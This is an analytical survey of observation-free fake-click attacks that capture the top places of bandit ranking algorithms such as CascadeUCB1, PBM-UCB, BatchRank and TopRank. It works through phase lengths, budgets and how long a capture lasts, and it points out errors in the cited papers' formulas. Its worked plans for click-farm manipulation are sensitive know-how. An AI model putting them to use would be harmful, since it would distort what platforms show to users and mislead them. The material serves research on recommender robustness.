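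## How can fake users who see nothing capture the top K?

The attacker in Zuo and colleagues' work uses running totals of the clicks on the target and its rivals to decide each deletion. Fake users who see only their own sessions don't have those totals, but they can work out the algorithm's records if they are its first users, because every entry then comes from them. UCB algorithms don't choose at random, so a group that agrees in advance what to click can calculate how many looks and clicks the algorithm will have recorded for each item. When the group stops, the records are so lopsided that genuine users don't correct them before the horizon.

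### The attack on a single place

*Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) describes such an attack for the multi-armed bandit. The attacker sets every item's reward, between 0 and 1, before the algorithm makes its choice. For the first $C_1$ rounds, the attacker sets every reward to 0. For the next $C_2$ rounds, the attacker sets the target item's reward to 1 and keeps all others at 0. After that, the attacker does nothing.

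The attack depends on setting the target's own reward to 0, along with the rivals'. The attacker of Jun and colleagues never changes the target's reward, so the algorithm soon prefers the target and shows the rivals less and less. Each rival then receives only a little false feedback, and the attacker has to suppress it again whenever the algorithm shows it. If all items look equally bad, the algorithm keeps dividing the rounds equally among them, and every rival builds up a long record of zero rewards.

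Xu and colleagues simulated 50,000 rounds with two items, a better one with a mean reward of 0.9 and a target with a mean reward of 0.8. They set $C_1$ to 34 and $C_2$ to 66. Their version of UCB adds the bonus $\sqrt{\log T/N}$, which uses the horizon T, whereas CascadeUCB1 uses the current round t. After 34 rounds without a reward, each item has 17 showings and an index of 0.798, just below the target's true mean. The target then earns a reward of 1 in nearly all of the next 66 rounds, which lifts its average to about 0.8. The better item's index stays at 0.798, because it changes only when the algorithm shows that item. Barring very bad luck, the target's index stays higher, because genuine rewards keep its average near 0.8 and the bonus adds to it. In the simulation, the algorithm almost never chose the better item again.

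For L items and a target with mean reward μ, they proved that O(L log T/μ²) corrupted rounds are enough to make UCB choose the target in all but O(L log T/μ²) rounds, with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

Other algorithms share UCB's weakness. Xu and colleagues call an algorithm mean-based if its choices depend only on each item's average reward and number of showings, and it favours items with higher averages. They proved that every mean-based algorithm with sublinear regret on honest data has linear regret on some problem when an attacker interferes. An average and a count don't record the order in which rewards arrived, so a mean-based algorithm cannot detect that all the failures came at the beginning.

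The attacker needs to know μ to set the length of the phases. If μ is unknown, Xu and colleagues let the attacker watch the target's genuine rewards during the first phase, while replacing them with zeros, until the estimate of μ is good enough. An attacker who does this is no longer blind. By the paper's stopping rule, an item like film 10, with a click rate of 0.082, would need about 17,600 observations over a horizon of 500,000 rounds.

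### The three phases against CascadeUCB1

Chattopadhyay and colleagues extended the attack to lists. Their attack on CascadeUCB1, which they call CascadeOFA, has to fill all K places with chosen items, although a cascade user can click only one item per round. The group therefore picks K items, which are its targets plus arbitrary companions if it has fewer than K targets. It also picks a threshold $w_m$ with

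$$0<w_m<\min\left\{\frac1K,\;w_{\min}\right\},$$

where $w_{\min}$ is the lowest attraction probability among the chosen items. The attack then runs as follows:

1. For $C_1=L\left\lceil\dfrac{\alpha\log T}{K w_m^2}\right\rceil$ rounds, the fake users click nothing.
2. For $C_2=K\left\lceil\dfrac{w_mKC_1/L+L-K+1}{1-Kw_m}\right\rceil$ rounds, they click one chosen item at a time. The phase has K sub-phases of equal length. In sub-phase i, each fake user clicks chosen item i if it is in the list and otherwise clicks nothing.
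3. From then on, all feedback is genuine.

The brackets $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ mean rounding up. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the attack on the ten films, with films 4, 7 and 10 as the chosen items, K = 3, α = 1.5 and T = 500,000. Film 10 is the weakest of the three at 0.082, so they set $w_m$ to 0.08. The first phase then lasts

$$C_1=10\times\left\lceil\frac{1.5\times13.12}{3\times0.0064}\right\rceil=10\times\lceil1025.2\rceil=10{,}260$$

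rounds, and the second lasts

$$C_2=3\times\left\lceil\frac{0.08\times3{,}078+8}{1-0.24}\right\rceil=3\times\lceil334.5\rceil=1{,}005 .$$

The total is 11,265 fake rounds, or 2.3% of the horizon.

The fake users click nothing in 91% of those rounds. If the lists in the first phase mix the ten films evenly, a genuine user would also have clicked nothing in about 63% of rounds, so the group withholds a click that a genuine user would have given in only about 3,750 of the 10,260 rounds. The balance between clicks and non-clicks depends on how attractive the chosen items are. In the two-item simulation of Xu and colleagues, two thirds of the fake rounds rewarded the target because its average had to rise from 0 to about 0.8. Film 10's average only has to reach 0.08, so a few hundred clicks are enough.

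### Where the two phase lengths come from

During the first phase every average is zero, so the items differ only in their bonuses. The algorithm lists the items with the fewest looks, and because nobody clicks, the fake user looks at all K of them. The items take turns, and at the end each has $KC_1/L$ looks, which is 3,078 in the example. An item with N looks and no clicks has the index $\sqrt{\alpha\log t/N}$. This stays at or below $w_m$ up to round T if

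$$N\ge\frac{\alpha\log T}{w_m^2},$$

which is 3,076 looks for the ten films. Using log T here instead of the logarithm of the current round is what makes the attack last. The bonus of an unlisted item keeps growing with log t, and the fake users have to give each rival enough rejections to absorb all the growth until the horizon. That is also why the budget is proportional to log T.

The length of the second phase comes from a worst-case count. When a sub-phase starts, the item to be clicked may not be in the list. The places not occupied by items from earlier sub-phases rotate among the remaining items, so the wait is at most L − K + 1 rounds, here 8. Every later round of the sub-phase brings a click. At worst, fake users look at the item in every round of the second phase, including those in which they click something else. Its average is then at least

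$$\frac{C_2/K-(L-K+1)}{KC_1/L+C_2},$$

and requiring this to be at least $w_m$ gives the formula for $C_2$. In the example it is 327/4,083, or 0.0801.

This also explains the condition $w_m<1/K$. In the worst case, a longer second phase gives each item one click for every K additional looks, so the item's average can approach 1/K but never pass it. As $w_m$ approaches 1/K, the denominator $1-Kw_m$ goes to zero and the length of the phase grows without bound. For films with attraction probabilities around 0.1, the condition doesn't matter because $w_{\min}$ is far below one third.

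Equal sub-phases use slightly more rounds than necessary. The first chosen item needs more clicks than the last because the fake users keep looking at it and rejecting it while they promote the other two. By the same worst-case count, sub-phases of 327, 301 and 277 rounds would be enough, which saves 100 rounds. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also suggest giving the earlier items more rounds, but their printed formula gives the last sub-phase no rounds.

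### Why the rivals don't come back before T

At the end of the second phase, exactly K items have an index above $w_m$, so they fill the list's K places. Rivals can return to the list only if a chosen item's index falls below $w_m$ or a rival's index rises above $w_m$.

A rival isn't in the list, so users never look at it, and its record stays at 3,078 or slightly more looks with no clicks. Its index still rises with log t, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that it stays constant after the attack. The first phase was long enough to keep the index below $w_m$ until round T.

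A chosen item is in the list, so genuine users now add to its record. Suppose the item had m looks during the attack, with an average of at least $w_m$, and has had n genuine looks since. Apart from luck, its genuine clicks arrive at the rate $w_a$, which is above $w_m$, so its overall average stays above $w_m$ too. To allow for bad luck, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. With high probability, the number of genuine clicks is at least $nw_a-\sqrt{n\log t}$. The index is then at least

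$$\frac{m w_m+n w_a}{m+n}+\frac{\sqrt{\alpha(m+n)\log t}-\sqrt{n\log t}}{m+n}.$$

The first fraction is above $w_m$. The second is positive because α is greater than 1, so the algorithm's uncertainty bonus more than offsets the bad luck. This bonus, which normally keeps good items from being dropped too early, here protects the attacker's items.

The table shows film 1, the most popular, and film 10, the weakest of the chosen three. The last row shows what happens if film 10 stays in third place, below films 4 and 7, for the rest of the run and collects clicks at its true rate.

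| Moment | Film 1: looks | Film 1: clicks | Film 1: index | Film 10: looks | Film 10: clicks | Film 10: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of first phase (round 10,260) | 3,078 | 0 | 0.067 | 3,078 | 0 | 0.067 |
| End of second phase (round 11,265) | about 3,078 | 0 | 0.067 | at most 4,083 | at least 327 | at least 0.139 |
| Horizon (round 500,000) | about 3,078 | 0 | 0.080 | about 389,000 | about 31,900 | 0.089 |

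After 500,000 rounds, the algorithm still has no record of a single click on the film that a third of users would click.

The same calculation shows why the threshold has to be below the attraction probability of the weakest chosen item. If the group had set $w_m$ to 0.1 to save effort, the first phase would have taken only 6,570 rounds, and each rival would have had 1,971 looks. But film 10's index would have fallen towards 0.082 as genuine looks accumulated, while film 1's index would have risen towards 0.1, overtaking film 10's before round 150,000. Genuine users would then have clicked film 1 in about a third of their looks, which would have quickly raised its average, and the algorithm would have kept it in the list.

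### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

According to Theorem 3.1 of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, an attacker using CascadeOFA can manipulate O(log T) rounds and make CascadeUCB1 list every target item in all but O(log T) of the T rounds, with probability exceeding 1 − K/T. The algorithm's regret is then Ω(T) if at least one target item is outside the best K.

For the ten films, the failure probability K/T is 0.0006%. If the attack succeeds, the list consists of films 4, 7 and 10, in some order, throughout the last 488,735 rounds. Each of those rounds loses 0.281 expected clicks, so the theorem's proof implies a regret of at least about 137,500.

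The proof of the probability has a gap. Chattopadhyay and colleagues take the bound of 1/T on each item's chance of failure from Xu and colleagues, whose algorithm has log T in the bonus. The bonus in CascadeUCB1 has log t, which is smaller, so it covers less bad luck in the early rounds of the third phase. The gap can be closed with a different count. After n genuine looks at an item, at least $C+n$ rounds have passed, where $C=C_1+C_2$. Adding up the chances of failure over all values of n gives at most

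$$\sum_{n\ge1}(C+n)^{-2\alpha}\le\frac{C^{\,1-2\alpha}}{2\alpha-1}$$

per item. With α = 1.5 and C = 11,265, this is about 4 in a billion, while 1/T is 2 in a million, so the guarantee for the ten films holds easily. But C grows only like log T, so for extremely long horizons, or for α close to 1, this bound is larger than 1/T. The probability of success still tends to one, so the attack still succeeds in the sense used here, but perhaps not as fast as 1 − K/T.

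### Why earlier stop-early attacks failed against UCB

Wang and colleagues had already proposed an attack in which the attacker falsifies clicks for a while and then quits. It works on algorithms that permanently discard items that look inferior. But a UCB algorithm never discards anything, so once the attacker leaves, genuine feedback on the other items gradually reveals which ones users prefer.

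Chattopadhyay and colleagues adapted this attack to CascadeUCB1 in a simple form. From the first round, each fake user clicks the highest-placed target in the list, or nothing if the list has no target. Suppose film 4 is the first target to appear. Fake users click it every time they see it, so its average is 1, and the algorithm places a rival above it only while the rival's bonus is greater than 1. A rival can therefore get about 14 looks by round 11,265. In all other rounds, fake users click film 4 in first place and never look at the films below it.

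After 11,265 fake rounds, film 1 therefore has about 14 rejections, compared with the 3,078 CascadeOFA would have given it. Genuine users who aren't interested in film 4 go on to the second and third places, and about a hundred views from them are enough to outweigh 14 rejections. The algorithm soon finds that users like films 1 and 2 and gives them those places. Only film 4 keeps its place, because of its some 11,000 fake clicks, and its average falls as genuine users keep ignoring it. Most of the fake clicks went to an item whose average could not rise further, while its rivals' records stayed nearly empty.

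Clicking the target early is therefore counterproductive, because it removes the rivals from view before the algorithm has enough evidence that they are bad. CascadeOFA delays the clicks until every rival has been rejected often enough to stay out of the top K until T.

### The position-based version

The attack on PBM-UCB, called PBMOFA, has the same three phases. Users of a position-based list can click several items in one round, so fake users can promote all K chosen items together, and the second phase needs no sub-phases. To imitate the click model, each fake user makes a random draw for each place and counts place i as seen with probability $p_i$. The user clicks nothing in the first phase, and in the second clicks every chosen item in a place counted as seen. Without the draws, the fake clicks would stand out, because an item clicked at every showing in a place where users look 85%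 of the time would have an estimated attraction of 1/0.85, or 1.18, which no genuine item could sustain.

The threshold must again be below $w_{\min}$, and also below $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda=p_1/p_K$ is the ratio between the looking probabilities of the first and last places. The first phase lasts

$$C_1=\left\lceil\frac LK\left(\frac{\lambda^2\alpha\log T}{w_m^2p_K^2}+1\right)\right\rceil$$

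rounds. The factor $\lambda^2$ is there because the items no longer take turns exactly. An item that has mostly been in last place has a larger bonus than one shown equally often in first place, so the algorithm shows it more. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove by induction that one item can have at most $\lambda^2$ times as many showings as another, plus one. Every item then gets at least $\alpha\log T/(w_m^2p_K^2)$ showings, and its index is at most $w_m$.

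The second phase lasts

$$C_2=\left\lceil\frac{L(\lambda^2\gamma\log T+1)}{K}\right\rceil,\qquad \gamma=\frac{2\rho\eta+1+\sqrt{4\rho\eta+1}}{2\eta^2},$$

with

$$\rho=p_1w_m\left(\frac{KC_1}{\log T}-\frac{(L-1)\alpha}{w_m^2p_K^2}\right),\qquad \eta=p_K-p_1w_m .$$

The bracket in ρ, multiplied by log T, is the most times a single item could have been shown in the first phase. In the second phase, a chosen item needs another $\gamma\log T$ showings to bring its average up to $w_m$, even after an unlucky series of draws.

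With probability above 1 − 2K/T, PBMOFA makes PBM-UCB list every target in at least T − O(log T) rounds by manipulating O(log T) rounds (Theorem 3.2). One K/T bounds the chance of unlucky draws by the fake users, and the other bounds the chance of unlucky outcomes with genuine users in the third phase. The regret is again linear.

The numbers that Chattopadhyay and colleagues report for this attack don't match their formulas. Their example has the same ten films, horizon, α and threshold, with films 8, 9 and 10 as the chosen items and looking probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The fourth version of the paper contains both the formulas and the reported lengths:

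| | First phase | Second phase | Total | Share of 500,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the printed formulas | 17,728 | 6,876 | 24,604 | 4.9% |
| Reported | 11,507 | 1,304 | 12,811 | 2.6% |

Rounding can't explain a difference this large. The reported first phase, $C_1$ = 11,507, also doesn't fit the formula for the second, because it makes the number under the square root in γ negative. Those 11,507 rounds fill only 34,521 places, but the proof requires about 4,257 showings of each film, or 42,570 in total. One line in the proof leaves out the factor $p_K^2$, but leaving it out of the formula gives 12,810 rounds for the first phase, which doesn't match the reported figure either.

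The shorter attack, with 11,507 rounds, can still work. If the chosen films take turns evenly in the three places, users look at them 90% of the time on average, and about 12,700 rounds without clicks would keep every rival's index below 0.08 until the horizon. With 11,507 rounds, a rival's index reaches about 0.084 by round 500,000. Film 10, the weakest chosen film, should then have an index of about 0.089, so the rivals stay out, though by a smaller margin. This fits the successful simulations that Chattopadhyay and colleagues report, but Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover an attack this short. Its guarantee requires 24,604 rounds.

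The formula can also greatly overestimate the length of the first phase. Its main term grows with $p_1^2/p_K^4$, which is only 1.7 for looking probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. For the steeper probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 from Lagrée and colleagues, this ratio is 100, and the formula gives a first phase of over a million rounds, twice the horizon. A direct estimate, again assuming that the films take turns evenly, gives about 28,500 rounds. The theorem is correct about growth with log T, but its constants are a poor guide to how many fake users the attack needs when few users look at the last place.

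### Ordinary users as the attackers

Chattopadhyay and colleagues relate their attack to the literature on algorithmic collective action, which studies how users can coordinate the data they give a learning system to change its behaviour. In one study they cite, music listeners promote songs by reordering their playlists. Similarly, a group of ordinary users could use CascadeOFA to promote what Chattopadhyay and colleagues call "unattractive yet socially beneficial content".

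The attack suits such a group in one way, because each member only has to open a list and follow a simple rule, which in most sessions means clicking nothing.

But the attack would require a lot of discipline. Members would have to ignore film 10 for the first 10,260 sessions, and those who joined because they like the film would be the most tempted to click it early. Members would also need a shared count of sessions to know which phase the attack is in. As the theorem is stated, they would have to supply every one of the platform's first 11,265 sessions.

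The content also has to be attractive enough that genuine users click it at a rate above $w_m$. The first phase grows with $1/w_m^2$, so the least popular items need the largest groups. The method works whether or not the content is beneficial, so a click farm hired by a seller could use it, with the same number of sessions, to promote a bad product.

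## How small is a logarithmic budget in practice, and how long does the capture last?

The number of fake rounds in CascadeOFA is roughly a constant times log T. Each of the L items needs about $\alpha\log T/w_m^2$ rejections, and one fake session delivers K of them, so the constant is about

$$\frac{\alpha L}{K w_m^2}.$$

For the ten films, with a threshold $w_m$ of 0.08, this is 781, and the second phase raises it to about 855. The logarithm varies little, from 9.2 for a horizon of ten thousand rounds to 18.4 for a hundred million, so whether the attack needs few fake clicks depends mainly on the constant. The table keeps the inputs that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used and changes only the horizon.

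| Horizon T | First phase | Second phase | Total fake rounds | Share of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,200 | 714 | 7,914 | 79% |
| 100,000 | 9,000 | 885 | 9,885 | 9.9% |
| 500,000 | 10,260 | 1,005 | 11,265 | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,800 | 1,056 | 11,856 | 1.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 14,400 | 1,398 | 15,798 | 0.016% |

Each tenfold increase in the horizon adds about 1,970 fake rounds. If the horizon is shorter than about 7,700 rounds, the attack as prescribed takes longer than the horizon, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

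### Click rates and the number of items

The other inputs matter far more than T. The next table keeps the horizon at 500,000 rounds.

| Items L | Places K | Threshold $w_m$ | Fake rounds | Share of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.12 | 5,367 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.08 | 11,265 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.04 | 42,717 | 8.5% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 662,234 | 132% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.08 | 103,959 | 21% |
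| 100 | 10 | 0.08 | 47,670 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.08 | 1,030,914 | 206% |

Halving the threshold roughly quadruples the budget. The threshold has to be below the lowest click rate among the chosen items, including the companions. The theorem allows any companions, but unpopular ones force a lower threshold and so a larger budget. If the group only wants film 4 in the list and picks films 1 and 2 as companions, the lowest click rate is 0.125, so the group can set the threshold to 0.12 and needs 5,367 fake rounds. With films 7 and 10 as companions, it needs 11,265, about twice as many.

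The budget grows in proportion to the number of items because the first phase has to push all of them down. With a horizon of 500,000 rounds and a threshold of 0.08, the budget exceeds the horizon when there are 485 or more items. Longer lists help because each fake session rejects more items, but the threshold must be below 1/K, where K is the list length. With ten places, the threshold must be below 0.1, and at 0.08 the second phase alone takes 16,870 rounds, over a third of the total budget.

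Published click rates differ by a factor of about a hundred. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) describes public logs from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop. In one week of November 2019, a recommender with three places and 80 candidate items recorded 13.5 million impressions. Users clicked randomly chosen items 0.35% of the time and items chosen by the shop's own bandit algorithm 0.50% of the time. The shop did not use CascadeUCB1, but its figures can be put into the formula. With a threshold of 0.003 and a horizon of one week's impressions, the attack would take 73 million fake rounds, more than five times the week's traffic.

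The click rate per impression understates the attraction probability because some shoppers never look at the item. If they looked at only half of the items shown, the threshold could be 0.006, and the attack would still take 18 million rounds. With a threshold of 0.003, the attack is shorter than the horizon only when the horizon exceeds about 81 million rounds. With a horizon of a billion rounds, the attack would take 9% of them.

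At the other extreme, *CTR-Sink* (2025), a paper on predicting clicks with language models, describes an industrial log of about 100 million exposures and 200,000 items, with a click rate of 33.44%. That rate would allow a threshold of 0.25 with three places. But if a single ranker chose among all 200,000 items, the attack would take 32 million of 100 million rounds. The average click rate probably also makes the attack look easier than it is, since a platform mostly shows items it expects users to click, and the target is one it would leave out.

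For very unpopular targets, a different kind of attack needs a smaller budget. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, study a single place and an attacker who plants false records in the algorithm's data before it starts. They point out that the budget of the earlier blind attack by Xu and colleagues is no longer sublinear once the target's click rate falls to around $\sqrt{L\log T/T}$, which is 1.6% for ten items and 500,000 rounds. Their own attack adds false clicks on the target as well as false rejections of its rivals. If genuine users almost never click the target, keeping its average at some level ρ until the end takes about ρT false clicks, and keeping the rivals below ρ takes a number of false rejections proportional to $L\log T/\rho^2$. The total is smallest when two thirds of it goes to false clicks on the target, and it then grows like $T^{2/3}(L\log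 T)^{1/3}$.

For ten items and 500,000 rounds, the leading term of the formula is about 77,000 false records, or 15% of the number of rounds. Holding nine rivals below a rate of 1% with rejections alone would take about 2.7 million false records. So the budget for attacking an unpopular item can still be sublinear, but not logarithmic.

### How long the capture lasts

Theorem 3.1 covers only the rounds up to T. The estimates below for later rounds are calculations from the index formula, not published results, although Zeng and colleagues proved that the waiting time has the same exponential form when there is only one place.

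A rival with N rejections and no clicks has the index $\sqrt{\alpha\log t/N}$, and it returns when this passes the index of the weakest listed item. Genuine clicks keep the weakest item's average near its true rate $w_{\min}$, so, apart from bad luck, the rival stays out at least until round

$$t^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{N\,w_{\min}^2}{\alpha}\right).$$

In the running example, N is 3,078, α is 1.5 and the weakest chosen film, film 10, has a rate of 0.082. This gives about 980,000 rounds. Film 10 also has a small uncertainty bonus, which delays the crossing. If the film stays in third place, the two indices meet at around round 2.9 million, so the capture lasts nearly six times as long as the 500,000 rounds the group planned for.

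As in the attack on a single place, the capture's lifetime grows exponentially with the number of rejections, which is why the budget is logarithmic in T. Another 514 rejections per rival, or about 1,900 more fake rounds, make $t^*$ ten times longer. If the group shortens the first phase by a fifth, about 2,050 rounds, the capture ends at around round 480,000 instead of 2.9 million. The formula for the first phase therefore gives about a quarter more rounds than the group needs at this horizon.

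The capture would also end gradually, starting at about round 2.9 million, when the algorithm begins trying the rivals in film 10's place. A rejection lowers a rival's index by about 0.000014, while a click raises it by about 0.0003, so one click makes up for more than 20 rejections. A film's index therefore tends to rise if more than about 4% of viewers click it, and all seven rivals exceed that rate. The first rival to get a click will usually keep the place, and it is more likely to be film 1, 2 or 3 than one of the others.

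Once film 1 has replaced film 10, the weakest film in the list is film 7, with a rate of 0.099. The other six rivals still have roughly 3,000 rejections each, and their indices won't reach 0.099 until about round 540 million. By the same formula, reaching film 4's rate of 0.125 would take 84 trillion rounds. The algorithm could therefore keep films 2 and 3 off the list for hundreds of millions of rounds after adding film 1.

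These estimates assume that the platform adds no new items. The attack only holds back films that were already there during the first phase. A new film has no rejections and a large bonus, so the algorithm shows it to genuine users straight away. If they click it more often than film 10, it takes film 10's place. On a news site, where the items change every day, a capture could not last long.

The analysis also assumes that click rates are stable. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (Kim, 2026) examined 86 comparisons from 71 real online experiments. In every comparison, the overall rate shared by the competing versions moved more than the difference between them, about 25 times more across the whole set. A fall in the overall rate shortens the capture, because the chosen films' averages fall with it while the rivals' indices depend only on old rejections and elapsed time. If all genuine click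 rates dropped by 10% right after the attack, film 10 would lose its place before round 600,000. A general rise would make the capture last longer.

The exponential waiting time also lets an attacker spread out the false records. Zeng and colleagues consider a platform that would notice a sudden burst of them. Their attacker adds a small batch against a rival, then waits a calculated number of rounds, short enough that the rival cannot return before the next batch. The total number of false records has the same bound as when the attacker adds them all at once. But the attacker needs the current averages of both the target and the rival to calculate the wait, so a blind group could not use this method.

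### What the group must know in advance

CascadeOFA requires a value for T, but a wrong guess makes little difference. A group that plans for a horizon ten times too long wastes about 1,970 rounds.

The exploration parameter α matters more. If the group assumes 1.5 and the platform uses 2, the rivals' bonuses are larger than planned, and film 10 loses its place near round 380,000. The group can protect itself by assuming a higher α, but the number of fake clicks it needs rises in proportion.

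A group needs many more fake rounds if it doesn't know the click rate of its weakest chosen film. If it is sure only that all its films have rates above 0.04, it must set its threshold at 0.04 and needs 42,717 fake rounds, compared with 11,265 for a group that knows the rate. The members can't measure the rate as they go because they see only their own sessions.

The plan also assumes that the algorithm updates its list after every session, but Kim notes that real services often update daily or weekly. In the ten-film example, each sub-phase of the second phase lasts 335 sessions and relies on the next chosen film appearing within eight updates. If the list stayed the same all day, a whole sub-phase could pass before the film appeared. The group would have to plan in days rather than sessions, and know when the updates happen.

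### Genuine sessions and existing records

The plan allows no real customers in the first 11,265 sessions. At ZOZOTOWN's rate of 13.5 million impressions a week, that many sessions would take about eight minutes.

Suppose that a share h of the early sessions are genuine, spread evenly over the first phase. Film 1's average then settles near 0.336h instead of zero. Its index can never fall below that, so the attack can only work if 0.336h is below the threshold of 0.08, which means that fewer than 24% of the early sessions are genuine. Even below this limit, the rivals need more looks. An item with attraction probability $w_a$ now needs about

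$$\frac{\alpha\log T}{(w_m-h\,w_a)^2}$$

looks before its index stays below the threshold until T. For film 1, that is 3,076 looks with no genuine sessions, about 9,100 if 10% are genuine, and about 120,000 if 20% are. CascadeUCB1 provides these extra looks itself, because it keeps showing whichever item has the highest index.

When the looks for all ten films are added up, a 10% share of genuine sessions lengthens the first phase to about 16,000 rounds. The group supplies 14,500 of them, 40% more than without genuine users. With a 20% share, the phase lasts at least 120,000 rounds, since a user can look at film 1 only once per session. These figures are averages and ignore random variation. The limit on h, the genuine share, is the ratio of the threshold to the best rival's click rate, so a group promoting an item with a tenth of the best item's appeal would have to supply more than 90%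 of the early sessions.

Zeng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a single place, when genuine feedback on a suppressed rival arrives even though the algorithm isn't showing it. If the total amount of this feedback is sublinear in T, the attack can keep a sublinear budget. If it grows in proportion to T, the budget may have to as well.

An established ranker is even harder to capture. Suppose CascadeUCB1 has served 100,000 genuine sessions with film 1 in first place. Film 1 then has about 100,000 looks and an average of 0.336. To lower that average to 0.08, fake users have to add 3.2 rejections per look, which takes 320,000 fake rounds before allowing for the uncertainty bonus. The number of fake rounds needed grows in proportion to the length of the history, and the log T term is small by comparison. If the attack starts after a fixed fraction of the horizon, the budget is linear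 in T, and the attack no longer counts as successful under Zuo and colleagues' definition.

A less ambitious group could get by with fewer fake rejections by leaving films 1 and 2 in the list and replacing only film 3 with film 4. Lowering film 3's average from 0.163 to 0.12 takes about 0.36 rejections per genuine look, plus some extra for the bonus and for the weaker rivals. The number needed is still proportional to the history, but the factor is nine times smaller.

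A logarithmic budget therefore suits an attack on a ranker that has just started, such as one for a new product category or search query. Zeng, Poon and colleagues allow for some genuine data before the attack, but their theorems assume that the number of genuine observations per item stays bounded as T grows, and their experiments use five per item. They leave longer histories as an open question, because more genuine data makes the averages harder to move but also shrinks the rivals' uncertainty bonuses, so the attacker needs fewer rejections to keep a rival out once its average is low.

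## Do other ranking algorithms fall to the same budget?

CascadeUCB1 and PBM-UCB never drop an item permanently, so an attacker has to plan for competing items to return. BatchRank and TopRank, two other well-known ranking algorithms, make permanent decisions from early clicks, so capturing them takes far fewer fake clicks and the capture is permanent. Other attacks work without any knowledge of the algorithm, and the number of fake clicks they need depends mainly on how fast the algorithm learns.

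### BatchRank and its one-way splits

Zoghi, Tunys and colleagues introduced BatchRank in *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) for a broad class of click models, including the cascade and position-based models. It starts with all L items in one group for all K places. It shows the items evenly, in random order, until it has recorded feedback on each of them 16 log T times, and then calculates a lower and an upper limit for each item's click rate. If the lower limits of the best few items are above the upper limits of all the others, the group splits. The best items take the top places, the rest share the remaining places, and the counts in both groups restart from zero. If no split is possible, BatchRank removes items that are clearly too weak and repeats the test with four times as many showings per item.

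After BatchRank puts two items in different groups, it never compares them again. An item alone in the top group therefore keeps first place until round T, whatever users do.

Wang and colleagues built their attack-then-quit strategy on this. For $T_1$ rounds, the attacker reports a click on the target whenever it is in the list, and reports no other clicks. Then the attacker stops. By their Theorem 3, setting $T_1=16L\log T$ puts the target in first place in at least $T-T_1$ rounds and alters at most $KT_1$ entries. For the ten films and 500,000 rounds, that is 2,100 rounds of attack and at most 6,300 altered entries.

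The attack uses more fake clicks than it needs. After 210 recorded showings, a film with no clicks has an upper limit of 0.095, while a film clicked at every showing has a lower limit of 0.905. The proof gives this lower limit as 1, but the error doesn't affect the result. If no rival gets any clicks, clicks in about a quarter of the target's showings would be enough for a split. The attack could also stop earlier, because BatchRank needs four rounds to show ten films in three places, so its first test comes after about 840 rounds.

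The attacker's rule doesn't use genuine clicks, so fake users who see only their own lists could follow it. They would need 840 to 2,100 sessions, compared with 11,265 for CascadeOFA. The budget also doesn't depend on how attractive the target is, whereas against a UCB algorithm it grows with the inverse square of the target's click rate. Even an item that no genuine user ever clicks would stay first in BatchRank's ranking without a larger budget.

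The attack captures only one place, though. Once it ends, genuine clicks decide the other places, and the platform would eventually show film 10 followed by films 1 and 2. Under the cascade model, this list gets 0.515 clicks per round instead of 0.558, a loss of 8%. CascadeOFA fills the whole list and halves the platform's clicks.

### TopRank and its graph of preferences

TopRank, which Lattimore, Kveton and colleagues published in 2018, compares items in pairs. When item $i$ gets a click and item $j$ does not, the pair's score $S_{ij}$ rises by one, and in the opposite case it falls by one. $N_{ij}$ counts the rounds in which exactly one of the two got a click. TopRank records that $i$ is better than $j$ once

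$$S_{ij}\ge\sqrt{2N_{ij}\log\big(c\,T\sqrt{N_{ij}}\big)},$$

where $c$ is a constant of about 3.3. These records form a graph with an arrow from each loser to its winner. The items that no other item has beaten form the top block, the items beaten only by those form the next block, and so on. TopRank shuffles the items within each block and fills the list from the top block down. It updates scores only for pairs in the same block, so a recorded preference separates the two items and ends their comparison.

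An item outside the list counts as having no click, so one click on the target raises its score against all nine other films, even though the user saw only two of them. If the target gets every click, $S$ and $N$ both equal the number of its showings. At 500,000 rounds, the condition first holds at the 33rd showing, so 33 clicks put the target alone in the top block. At the start, the target is in the list in a fraction K/L of the rounds, so for ten films and three places the attack takes about 110 rounds on average.

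Wang and colleagues ask for $4\log(cT)$ showings, or 57 here, because that makes the proof simpler. Since the number of showings in a given number of rounds is random, they need a longer attack to be nearly certain of enough of them. Their Theorem 4 gives

$$T_1=\frac{4\log(cT)}{\dfrac KL+\dfrac14\left(1-\sqrt{1+\dfrac{8K}{L}}\right)},$$

or about 640 rounds for the ten films. The attack then succeeds with probability at least $1-(1/c+L^2)/T$, which is 99.98% here.

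Wang and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. In the 2023 preprint, they state that this $T_1$ is O((L/K) log T), but the formula grows faster than that. For small K/L, the two leading terms in the denominator cancel and leave about $2(K/L)^2$, so $T_1$ is about $2(L/K)^2\log(cT)$. With 1,000 items and ten places, the formula gives about 298,000 rounds, or 60% of a 500,000-round horizon.

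The attack itself doesn't need that many rounds. The square comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is a weak tool for rare events, such as one particular item out of 1,000 getting into the list. The Chernoff bound, which takes the rarity into account, shows that

$$T_1=8\,\frac LK\log(cT)$$

rounds give the required showings with the same probability of failure. That is about 11,500 rounds for 1,000 items and 380 for the ten films. The claim in the text is therefore true of the attack but not of the printed formula.

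Genuine sessions hinder the attack on TopRank much less than the attack on CascadeUCB1, which fails on the ten films if more than 24% of the early sessions are genuine. Suppose half of TopRank's early sessions come from genuine cascade users. Film 1 gains on film 10 in those sessions, but it appears in only 30% of the lists and gets a click in at most about a third of its showings, while the fake users click film 10 every time they see it. On average, film 10 still beats film 1 after about 500 sessions, 250 of them fake.

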